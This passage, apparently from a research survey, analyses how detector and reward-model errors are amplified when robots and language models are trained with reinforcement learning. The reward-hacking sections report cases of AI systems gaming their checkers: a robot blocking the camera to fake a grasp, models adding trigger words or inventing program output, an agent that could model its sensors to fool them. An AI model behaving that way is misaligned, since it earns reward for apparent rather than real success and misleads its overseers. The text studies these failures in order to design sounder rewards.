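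Real errors are rarely independent. Consecutive images are almost identical, so a detector that mistakes a jar for a cup in one image will probably do so in the next. As a rough model, suppose the 200 steps fall into ten blocks of 20, and each block is either entirely right or, with probability 1%, entirely wrong. The chance of at least one error is then only about 10%, but the error is much harder to catch. If errors were independent, requiring two detections in a row, as Hu and colleagues did before starting a grasp, would cut the chance of an error getting through from 87% to about 2%. In the block model this rule does nothing, because every false detection lasts 20 steps.

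### Objects the detector has no name for

A detector with a fixed list of classes cannot label an object "bowl" if "bowl" is not on the list. For each region of the image, a typical network computes one number per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 1. If the classes are cup, tray, person and background, and the network computes 2, 0.5, −1 and 0 for a region containing a bowl, "cup" gets a share of 0.71.

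The module's fixed list of classes has no correct label for a bowl, so the module reports a cup with 71% confidence. The confidence figure only compares the listed classes with one another, so it can be high for an object that belongs to none of them. If the module chooses "background" instead, it leaves the bowl out of its report, and the error becomes a missed object.

Open-set detectors add one, "unknown", for regions that look like an object but fit no class on the list well. The bowl in the tray then no longer counts as a cup. The programmer does have to decide what an unknown object should do to the reward, since it might be a bowl, or it might be a person under a blanket. (A reward can also be designed to stay uncertain about features it has not met before.)

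With an open-vocabulary detector, the programmer can add "bowl" to the prompts without retraining, but has to think of it first. If the only prompt is "cup", the bowl may still be the best match for that prompt in the image.

The detector in *SAM 3* has a separate component for this problem, which estimates whether the named object is in the image at all. The model multiplies that estimate by each candidate's score. If a bowl matches "cup" at 0.9 and the presence estimate is 0.4, the bowl's final score is 0.36, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 used in the paper's main tests.

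Training matters even more than this component. *SAM 3* added "hard negatives" to the training data, which are names of things that are absent from an image but that the model could easily think it sees. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient for judging whether an object was present rose from 0.44 without hard negatives to 0.68 with 30 per image, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guessing. The score for outlining objects that were present rose only from 62.4 to 62.8. A detector can therefore be good at locating cups but poor at recognising when there are none, and a reward for "a cup is in the tray" depends on both abilities.

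### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a system has an "unknown" label but handles it badly. A test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
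|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other (unknown) | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

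The sensors detected the pedestrian in time. But whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. A few consecutive positions would have shown that she was moving across the road. Without them, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

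This system did not use a reward, but a reward computed from the same tracks would have been badly wrong. A penalty for being on a collision course with a person would never have applied, because the software never reported a person. If the penalty covered any object, it would have begun 1.5 seconds before impact at the earliest.

Protecting against one kind of error can also make the other more harmful, as Uber's design shows. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

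After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included other changes, such as one for pedestrians crossing mid-block, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history. The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

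### What happens to learning

Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far an agent's performance falls as its detector gets worse. Their policy is a formula that computes the agent's next action from the positions and speeds of the objects on a game screen. They saved the detector at four points in its training and trained a new policy on each version. Average precision measures detector quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and rises when the detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. In the game *Adventure Island 3*, the results were:

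| Detector training completed | Average precision | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.7 | 1,091 |
| 50% | 68.2 | 2,271 |
| 80% | 77.9 | 2,681 |
| 100% | 85.5 | 3,250 |

The score fell roughly linearly, by about 49 points for each point of precision lost. When precision had dropped to half its original level, the score had dropped to a third.

In a second game, *Circus Charlie*, the researchers deleted detected objects at random. Deleting all the unimportant ones did not change the score. When they also deleted important ones, such as the fire rings that Charlie must avoid, the score fell from 7,690 to 4,200 at a 30% deletion rate and to 900 at 90%. A detector's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading, because the outcome depends on whether it finds the important objects.

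Splitting one object into several did little harm. The detector sometimes reported a fire ring as four pieces, and the policy learned to use one piece and ignore the rest. This worked because Zheng and colleagues degraded only the policy's input, and the game still kept the correct score. If the reward had depended on the number of rings detected, each split ring would have counted as four.

*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence about errors in the reward itself. It starts from earlier methods in which a person shows a robot a picture of the goal. A network compresses the current camera image and the goal picture into two lists of numbers, z and z_g, and the reward is the negative squared distance between them, −‖z − z_g‖². This is a problem because the network compresses everything in the picture, including the robot's own arm.

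Suppose the network keeps only two numbers, the positions of a puck and the robot's arm, and the goal picture has the puck at 5 and the arm at 0. If the robot pushes the puck to 5 but leaves its arm at 3, the reward is −9. If it leaves the puck at 3 and moves its arm to 0, the reward is −4. The robot gets a higher reward for getting the arm right than for getting the puck right, although the person who took the picture probably didn't care about the arm.

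*ROLL* removes the fixed background and the arm from each image and computes the reward from what remains. This brought back the problem of the hidden cup, because when the arm covered the puck, the remaining image was empty or nearly so, and the reward no longer reflected the puck's position. Wang and colleagues therefore added a network with a memory. They trained it by erasing parts of the object from some images and penalising any difference between its outputs for the altered and full images. In five simulated tasks, the complete system learned much faster than earlier methods and reached better final performance. The method assumes that the background is static and that the arm hides the object for only a few frames at a time.

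### How often do current trackers lose an identity?

Some tracking scores barely change when a tracker makes the errors that matter most to a reward. For example, a tracker might detect one dancer in all 100 frames where the dancer is visible, but assign the dancer a new identity halfway through.

- MOTA adds up missed objects, false detections and identity switches, divides by the number of true objects over all frames, and subtracts the result from 1. The single switch costs one part in 100, so the score is 99%.
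- IDF1 matches each real object to one track for the whole video and treats everything outside that match as an error. Half of the frames fall outside it, so the score is 50%.
- HOTA combines a score for detection with one for keeping detections of the same object together, by taking the square root of their product. Here these are 100% and 50%, so HOTA is 71%.

*Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) also distinguishes MOTA, which mostly reflects detection, from IDF1, which reflects identity. If an agent receives a reward once per object, the designer should look at IDF1 or HOTA.

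The gap is just as wide in practice. *DanceTrack* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2021) collected 100 videos, mostly of dance groups in matching clothes. It gave a simple tracker the true box for every dancer, so the tracker only had to link boxes between frames by their overlap. The tracker scored 98.7 on MOTA but 63.5 on IDF1, compared with 97.8 on IDF1 for the same method on ordinary footage of pedestrians. Perfect detection therefore does not guarantee correct identities when objects look alike and cross paths.

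Trackers have improved a great deal since then. *LiAM-SAM* (Francisco, D'Amico et al., 2026) reports a HOTA of 79.6 and an IDF1 of 83.6 on the *DanceTrack* test videos. Its system adds rules for what a tracker may store in its memory of each object. For example, when two tracks overlap, the system compares their recent motion to decide whether they are two dancers or one dancer counted twice.

On the 25 validation videos, these rules cut the number of identity switches from 36,210 to 1,416. If those videos are as long as the dataset's average of 53 seconds, about one switch per second remains in a scene with around nine dancers. That would still be far too many for a rule that rewards every new identity.

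Other scenes are harder. On MOT20, which shows dense crowds of pedestrians, *PI-MOT* (2026) reports a HOTA of 62.5, *GateMOT* (2026) 62.8, and *Hypergraph-State Collaborative Reasoning for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) 65.2. On BEE24, where the objects are tiny, tightly packed and look alike, *GateMOT* reports 48.4. Three cups on a table should be easier to track than any of these, unless the cups are identical and the robot's arm keeps covering them.

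### How often do current detectors misjudge what is there?

The usual test for detectors with large vocabularies is LVIS, a collection of about 100,000 images with 1,203 categories. To test detectors on unfamiliar objects, researchers often leave the 337 rarest categories out of training, as *LV-OSD* (2026) does. The main score is average precision over all categories.

*VL-SAM-V3* (2026), which was not trained on LVIS, scores 53.4 on a subset of LVIS images and 43.5 on the full validation set when given the category names. When a language model had to generate the names, the best score on the subset was 44.8. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in knowing which objects to look for.

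Average precision covers every possible confidence cut-off, so a score of 53 does not mean that 47% of detections are wrong. A reward rule needs one particular cut-off, so *SAM 3* counts only detections with a confidence above 0.5. Its main score multiplies accuracy in outlining objects by the correlation for judging whether they are present. The model scores 54.1, compared with 72.8 for people.

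At judging only whether the named object is present, the model scores 0.82 and people score 0.94. If half the images contained the object and both kinds of error were equally common, these scores would correspond to error rates of 9% and 3%. The test deliberately includes confusing names, so a robot in a familiar kitchen should make fewer errors. Counting is a more direct check for the cups task. *SAM 3* miscounted the objects in 6.2% of images in one test and 13.8% in another.

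General-purpose AI models, which designers also use to judge whether a robot has succeeded, have similar weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. In 16% of the failures, the error involved an object partly hidden or overlapping another. A rule about three cups in a tray depends on correct counts and positions, often while the robot's arm blocks part of the view.

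These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the models fail. Based on the published counts, perception errors spoiled an estimated 12% of the answers to questions with an image, averaged over all 18 models, including small and cheap ones. The best models got 96% to 98% of all answers right on a single try. The questions are harder than average for machines because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in current models.

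Using more computation when answering helps little with vision. Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low and measured how often it answered four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Its score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by 3.1 on visual ones.

Asking again does not reliably correct errors either. The five best models got all sixteen answers right for an average of 86% of the question groups. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

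## When does an optimizing agent exploit an error instead of merely suffering from it?

Suppose a detector checks after each attempt whether the red cup is in the tray, and the robot earns 1 if the detector reports success. The detector makes mistakes at constant rates. It reports success after a fraction a of the failed attempts (false positives) and failure after a fraction b of the successful ones (false negatives). If a policy succeeds with probability p, its expected computed reward is

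a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and the detector reports success after a fraction a of failures and misses a fraction b of successes. If each reported success earns a reward of 1, the expected computed reward is a + (1 − a − b)p. When a + b is below 1, a policy that succeeds more often also earns more computed reward. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, policies that succeed 40% and 60% of the time earn 0.48 and 0.62, so the better policy is still ahead, though the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14. When a + b is above 1, the detector reports success more often after failures than after successes, and the ranking reverses. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the same two policies earn 0.56 and 0.54.

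Most detectors meet this condition easily. The coffee sensor was right 99% of the time, but a third of its detections were false because coffee was rare. Its a + b is still only 0.02. If its signal were the reward, policies would keep the same ranking, and the gaps in their expected reward would shrink by 2%.

### Constant errors mostly cost time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this threshold on a language model that learned to write Python programs. Software ran each program against a set of tests, and the researchers then flipped some of the results at random. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try. After 1,410 training steps, the results were:

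| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | 1 − a − b | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever a + b was below 1, hardly changed at exactly 1, and lost nearly all its ability just above it. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, errors below the threshold slow learning without changing where it ends. The experiment supports the threshold better than it supports the claim about where learning ends, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. In their equations, errors do change the endpoint when training includes a penalty for leaving the initial policy, because training then settles where reward and penalty balance, and that point depends on 1 − a − b.

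All of this assumes that the two error rates stay fixed. Rad and colleagues mention that the rates may drift as the policy changes, but leave that case to future work.

### Errors that depend on the agent's actions

The error rates of a robot's detector usually depend on the camera's viewpoint, what the arm is covering, and which objects the robot handles. The policy influences all of these, so each policy has its own error rates a and b.

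Suppose the robot earns 1 if the perception module reports no cup outside the tray. One policy keeps its arm out of the way, while another tends to stop with its arm in front of a cup that is still on the table:

| Policy | True success | a | b | Expected computed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm out of the way | 60% | 2% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Arm in front of a cup | 10% | 70% | 5% | 0.73 |

For each policy, a + b is below 1, so the detector still distinguishes that policy's successes from its failures, but the worse policy earns more reward because it causes more false positives. Training has produced this kind of behaviour in simulation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that computed its reward.

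The clearest controlled evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small language models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then planted different errors in the checker.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Errors that depended on the answer could do lasting damage. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy stalled.

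In other runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy again stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

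To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a trigger were truly better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. Common triggers tended to cause collapse when they went with worse answers and a plateau when they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers usually died out because correct answers also earned the reward and crowded them out.

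A checker's error rate before training did not reliably predict how well training went. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This checker made fewer errors at the start than the one that accepted both, but training went worse, probably because its errors pushed the model consistently in one direction.

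False negatives did less harm, since a model can often learn to avoid them and still do the task. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. One model switched to Chinese, the other added repetitive words that misled the language-detection software, and both then improved at arithmetic. Similarly, a robot whose detector misses cups behind its arm could learn to pull the arm back, which does no harm. The tests used text models and errors deliberately added to the checker, but the same logic applies to any error that a policy can cause or avoid.

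### How optimization changes the mix of outcomes

It is possible to calculate which errors training will amplify. Designers often limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point, by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(x) be the probability of an execution x under the initial policy and π(x) its probability under the new one. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new policy's executions. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes the average of

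r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where r is the computed reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to get r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's complete sequence of states.

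Optimization therefore multiplies the probability of each execution by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger 1/β means stronger optimization. Constant errors multiply the reward gap between success and failure by 1 − a − b, which has the same effect as optimizing less strongly.

Consider an invented example in which a robot must put the red cup in the tray. At first it succeeds in 15% of its attempts, puts a different cup in the tray in 15%, and makes no progress in 70%. The second outcome is a wrong-object failure, an execution that performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. With 1/β = 4, the calculation is:

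| Outcome | Initial share | Computed reward r | e^(4r) | Initial share × e^(4r) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 0.65 | 13.5 | 2.02 | 39% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.60 | 11.0 | 1.65 | 32% |
| No progress | 70% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.56 | 30% |

The final shares are the products in the fifth column divided by their total, 5.23. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures have both more than doubled, even though success correctly receives the highest reward. Both gained share from attempts that made no progress.

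If the wrong object earned only 0.10, the final shares would be about 53% success, 6% wrong object and 41% no progress. The initial policy and the strength of optimization are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reward for the wrong object.

### Weak optimization and the average reward

For small values of 1/β, e^(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. An outcome with initial share q and mean reward m then ends up with a share of roughly

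q(1 + (m − M)/β),

where M is the initial policy's average reward over all outcomes. Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore grows exactly when its mean reward exceeds the average. In the example M is 0.33, so a wrong-object failure that earns 0.60 becomes more common. With a reward of 0.10 for the wrong object, M is 0.25 and the failure becomes rarer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for a different failure, chatbots' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to wrong-object failures and tests it in experiments with robot arms. To judge whether a reward is safe to optimize, a designer should therefore compare a failure's score with the average score as well as with the score for success. The average is often low early in training, because most attempts achieve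 little.

The average reward also rises during training, which eventually stops wrong-object failures from becoming more common. In the example, the average is 0.50 at 1/β = 4, and the failures' share keeps growing until the average reaches 0.60, when they make up about 37% of attempts.

Luo and colleagues add that the relevant average covers only the executions that an outcome can replace. Suppose 70% of the robot's attempts are fruitless because of a weak gripper that training cannot improve, and the policy can change only which cup it reaches for. Wrong-object failures can then replace, or be replaced by, only successes. Since 0.60 is less than 0.65, these failures fall from 15% to 13.5% of attempts, and successes rise to 16.5%. The same scores now lead to the opposite prediction, so the designer also has to know what the policy can change.

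### Strong optimization and the highest scores

As 1/β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, and the mean becomes a worse guide. Shapira and colleagues prove that rare executions with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

Suppose the detector usually recognises the wrong cup and pays 0.10 for it. In 5% of wrong-object failures, however, the cup ends up at an angle from which it looks exactly like the red one, and the robot earns 1. The mean reward for a wrong-object failure is then 0.145, well below the overall average of 0.26. The other numbers are as before:

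| Outcome | Initial share | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 6 | 1/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 30% | 57% | 37% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 13% | 25% | 61% |
| No progress | 70% | 57% | 18% | 2% |

Weak optimization makes the robot better in every respect. Stronger optimization raises successes further, but wrong-object failures also start to rise again, and in the last column they have replaced many of the successes. A designer who tested the reward only with weak optimization would have found nothing wrong.

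The formula assumes the policy can produce any mix of the executions it started with. But a neural network cannot adjust each execution separately, and training can produce behaviour the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first approximation when they train a whole network.

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The two trained policies in the red-cup example are such a pair under the original rewards, which give 0.60 for the wrong object. The policy that succeeds 39% of the time earns an average computed reward of 0.50, while the one that succeeds 53% of the time earns 0.46. The first policy therefore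 scores higher on the computed reward but lower on the intended reward, which counts only successes.

Constant errors with a + b below 1 are harmless by this definition, because the computed reward ranks all policies in the same order as the intended reward. Other differences between two rewards are rarely harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same.

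In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must pick a fixed set of rooms, a choice that earns more reward never cleans fewer rooms. If it can choose at random, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns more reward than one that always cleans the kitchen, but does half as much cleaning. When the robot is limited to a finite list of policies, there are always rewards that differ from the true one but are still safe, meaning that a policy that earns more of them never does worse on the true reward.

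Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be too strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never come near either one. Almost every reward computed from a detector will fail this test, so the definition doesn't help much in estimating how much harm to expect. The reweighting formula is more useful for that because it accounts for how often the initial policy produces each outcome.

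### Partially observed goals and corrupted rewards

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a cleaning robot as an example of "partially observed goals". If the robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. A blocked camera also satisfied the no-exceptions rule in the cups task, but here the robot has a reason to block it. In theory, a designer can always write an equivalent reward in terms of the robot's actions and observations, so that it gets no credit for a clean office when its eyes are closed. But such a reward often depends on a long history of what the robot did and saw, which makes it too complicated to use in practice.

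Everitt and colleagues formalised the problem in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function, which can vary by state, converts it into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The framework also covers agents that deliberately tamper with their reward. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) lists sensor malfunction and avoiding supervision among the framework's other uses.

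Their first result is that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is reversed to match, so the agent observes the same rewards. Since the agent cannot distinguish the two worlds, it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. The robot in the shower might suspect that the reward there is false, but if it bakes a cake instead, the cake's reward could be the false one.

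Everitt and colleagues then assume that some states are certainly free of corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, with no traps and many states with high true rewards. Even so, with ten risky states, two of them corrupt, an agent can lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. This holds both for an agent that maximizes the observed reward and for one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. Either agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that a falsely high reward is wrong.

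The way out is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example from a person's demonstrations or from an occasional careful human evaluation. If it can observe the reward of each state from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states in total, it can work out all the true rewards. In the second case it takes a majority vote, which the q corrupt states cannot win. (Choosing at random among states with high observed rewards can also help, provided that corrupt states are rare among them.)

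For a robot, this suggests looking at the tray from several positions. If glare spoils the view from one position, a majority vote over three views is enough to correct the error. But the proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is looking at. A jam jar that the detector mistakes for a cup from every side violates this assumption, so all three views produce the same error. Extra viewpoints therefore help much more with occlusion and glare than with objects that the detector confuses.

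### Exploitation without knowledge of the detector

The calculations above don't assume that the agent knows it has a detector or intends to fool it, only that behavior is selected by reward. Suppose the robot in the red-cup example does not learn. Software runs its policy four times and keeps the attempt with the highest reward, again with rewards of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20. The chance that none of the four attempts succeeds is 0.85⁴, or 52%, and the chance that all four make no progress is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The difference, 28%, is the chance that no attempt succeeds but at least one is a wrong-object failure, which the software then keeps. Selection has nearly doubled the share of wrong-object failures, from 15% to 28%, without changing the robot's policy.

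Training does the same thing gradually. Rad and colleagues compare it to natural selection, in which variants with above-average fitness spread. The arithmetic models learned to use "Certainly" and "python" from the reward alone, with no information that these words affected the checker. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a bug in the reward as "simply how the environment works" from the agent's point of view.

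Selection can only reinforce what the policy already does at least occasionally. Suppose one attempt in a million arranges objects in a way that earns the full reward of 1 without any cup in the tray. At 1/β = 4, optimization makes this about ten times as common, or one attempt in 100,000. Longer training or a weaker penalty could eventually make it frequent, but the error would hardly matter for a long time.

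An agent that can model the detector can exploit an error without first encountering it. If it can predict the detector's output for arrangements it has never tried, it can search for the one with the highest predicted reward and produce that arrangement on its first attempt. The rarity of an error in earlier data then offers little protection, and tests based on the initial policy's behaviour may miss the error entirely. Such an agent could also plan to interfere with its own sensors.

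An agent can use a model of the detector to exploit its errors or to avoid them, depending on what the agent maximizes. Everitt and colleagues compare two agents that learn equally well which states have corrupt rewards. The agent that maximizes observed reward can use this knowledge to seek out those states, while the agent that maximizes expected true reward avoids them. The second agent still needs enough independent information to identify the corrupt states.

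*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests preventing the agent from learning how its reward is produced, which it calls adversarial blinding. This would be hard to do for a robot with a camera without also making the robot worse at its task. The robot has to know what its arm is blocking to bring a hidden cup into view, and it could use the same knowledge to hide the cup.

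## What do robots learn from a visual reward that confuses objects?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is the original account of the simulated robot, cited by Skalse and colleagues, that blocked the camera's view of an object instead of grasping it. A person repeatedly compared two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picked the better one, and software fitted a reward function to those choices. On screen, a gripper held in front of the object looked like a grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the confusion to the single camera view. The OpenAI researchers solved this particular problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

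### Reward models for robots

Designers now often replace the human judge with a reward model, a network that takes a video of the robot and a written instruction and returns a score. It serves as both the perception module and the reward rule. It doesn't list the objects it detects, so a designer can't look up which cup or drawer a score refers to.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models to score a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures from them by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

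The larger model, RoboReward-8B, came first among 22 models on a test of 2,831 attempts with human-checked scores, with an average error of 0.67 points. Training a physical robot arm with its rewards raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, and at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 50%. With rewards from a person, the success rates were 90% and 75%.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a leading vision-language model that Google DeepMind had trained on robotics data, did worse as a reward. Success reached only 45% on the drawer and 10% on the monkey. Lee and colleagues show three of its mistakes:

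- The gripper missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave 5 out of 5.
- The robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave 2 out of 5.
- The robot held the monkey in the air above the towel without putting it down, and the model gave 5 out of 5.

The researchers then asked the model to describe each video. It named the objects correctly, including a can of green beans in the background. But it described a grasp and a pull in the first video that never happened, and its description of the second ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. A model can therefore recognise every object in a scene and still misjudge what happened to them. Newer models may handle these clips better, although the ones Kelly and colleagues tested still made many spatial errors.

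Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer, a rival reward model, on more than a million recordings, including many failures. For each video frame, Robometer estimates the task's progress and the probability that the robot has completed it. It also learned to compare two recordings and choose the one that better fits an instruction. In some pairs, one recording showed the wrong task, and its training target for progress was zero throughout. In a later test on such pairs, Robometer chose the right recording 97.6% of the time.

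Liang and colleagues also used Robometer and the smaller RoboReward model to train a robot to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot moved some other object. During training, it reported 51 successes, 45 of them false, while Robometer reported 18, all real. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward therefore improved the robot's performance even though most of the successes it reported were false, and someone looking only at the success rate would have missed the problem.

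### Opening the middle drawer

Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on a simulated cabinet whose drawers differ mainly in position. This is a harder case than a bowl, which looks different from most things around it. The instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the attempt succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts slightly open. If the robot fails at the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models can't access, determines the outcome.

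The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by removing the noise in steps. The policy first learned from demonstrations, and the researchers then trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 attempts per run. After each attempt, Robometer received eight images from the video, and its estimate of the probability of success was the reward.

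For comparison, other runs used the simulator's own completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open and reaches its maximum at 54 mm. The robot, cabinet and training method were otherwise the same. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and produced a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The changes afterwards, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
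|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, probability of success | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With every learned reward, the robot got better at opening the middle drawer but also opened the wrong drawer much more often. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five runs with the Robometer reward, and by at most 4.1 points in the five runs with the completion reward. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results. Only the reward differed between the two sets of runs, so it must have caused the difference in failures.

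Liang and colleagues used the published reward recipe for the bowl. It penalizes the robot for every step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

Wrong-object failures exclude attempts in which the robot opens both drawers, because those count as successes. Counting all attempts in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer shows the same pattern, with a rise of 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 under the completion signal.

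Luo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a different cabinet layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards, and the effect was smaller. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training with a version of the completion signal raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. The researchers then ran the old and new policies from the same starting conditions to see which outcomes changed. Across 2,560 such pairs, 302 attempts that had previously achieved neither outcome became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

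### Results on physical robots

The researchers then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row below covers 120 trials, and those for the two trained conditions are split evenly among three training runs:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
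| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. The difference in success could easily be due to chance.

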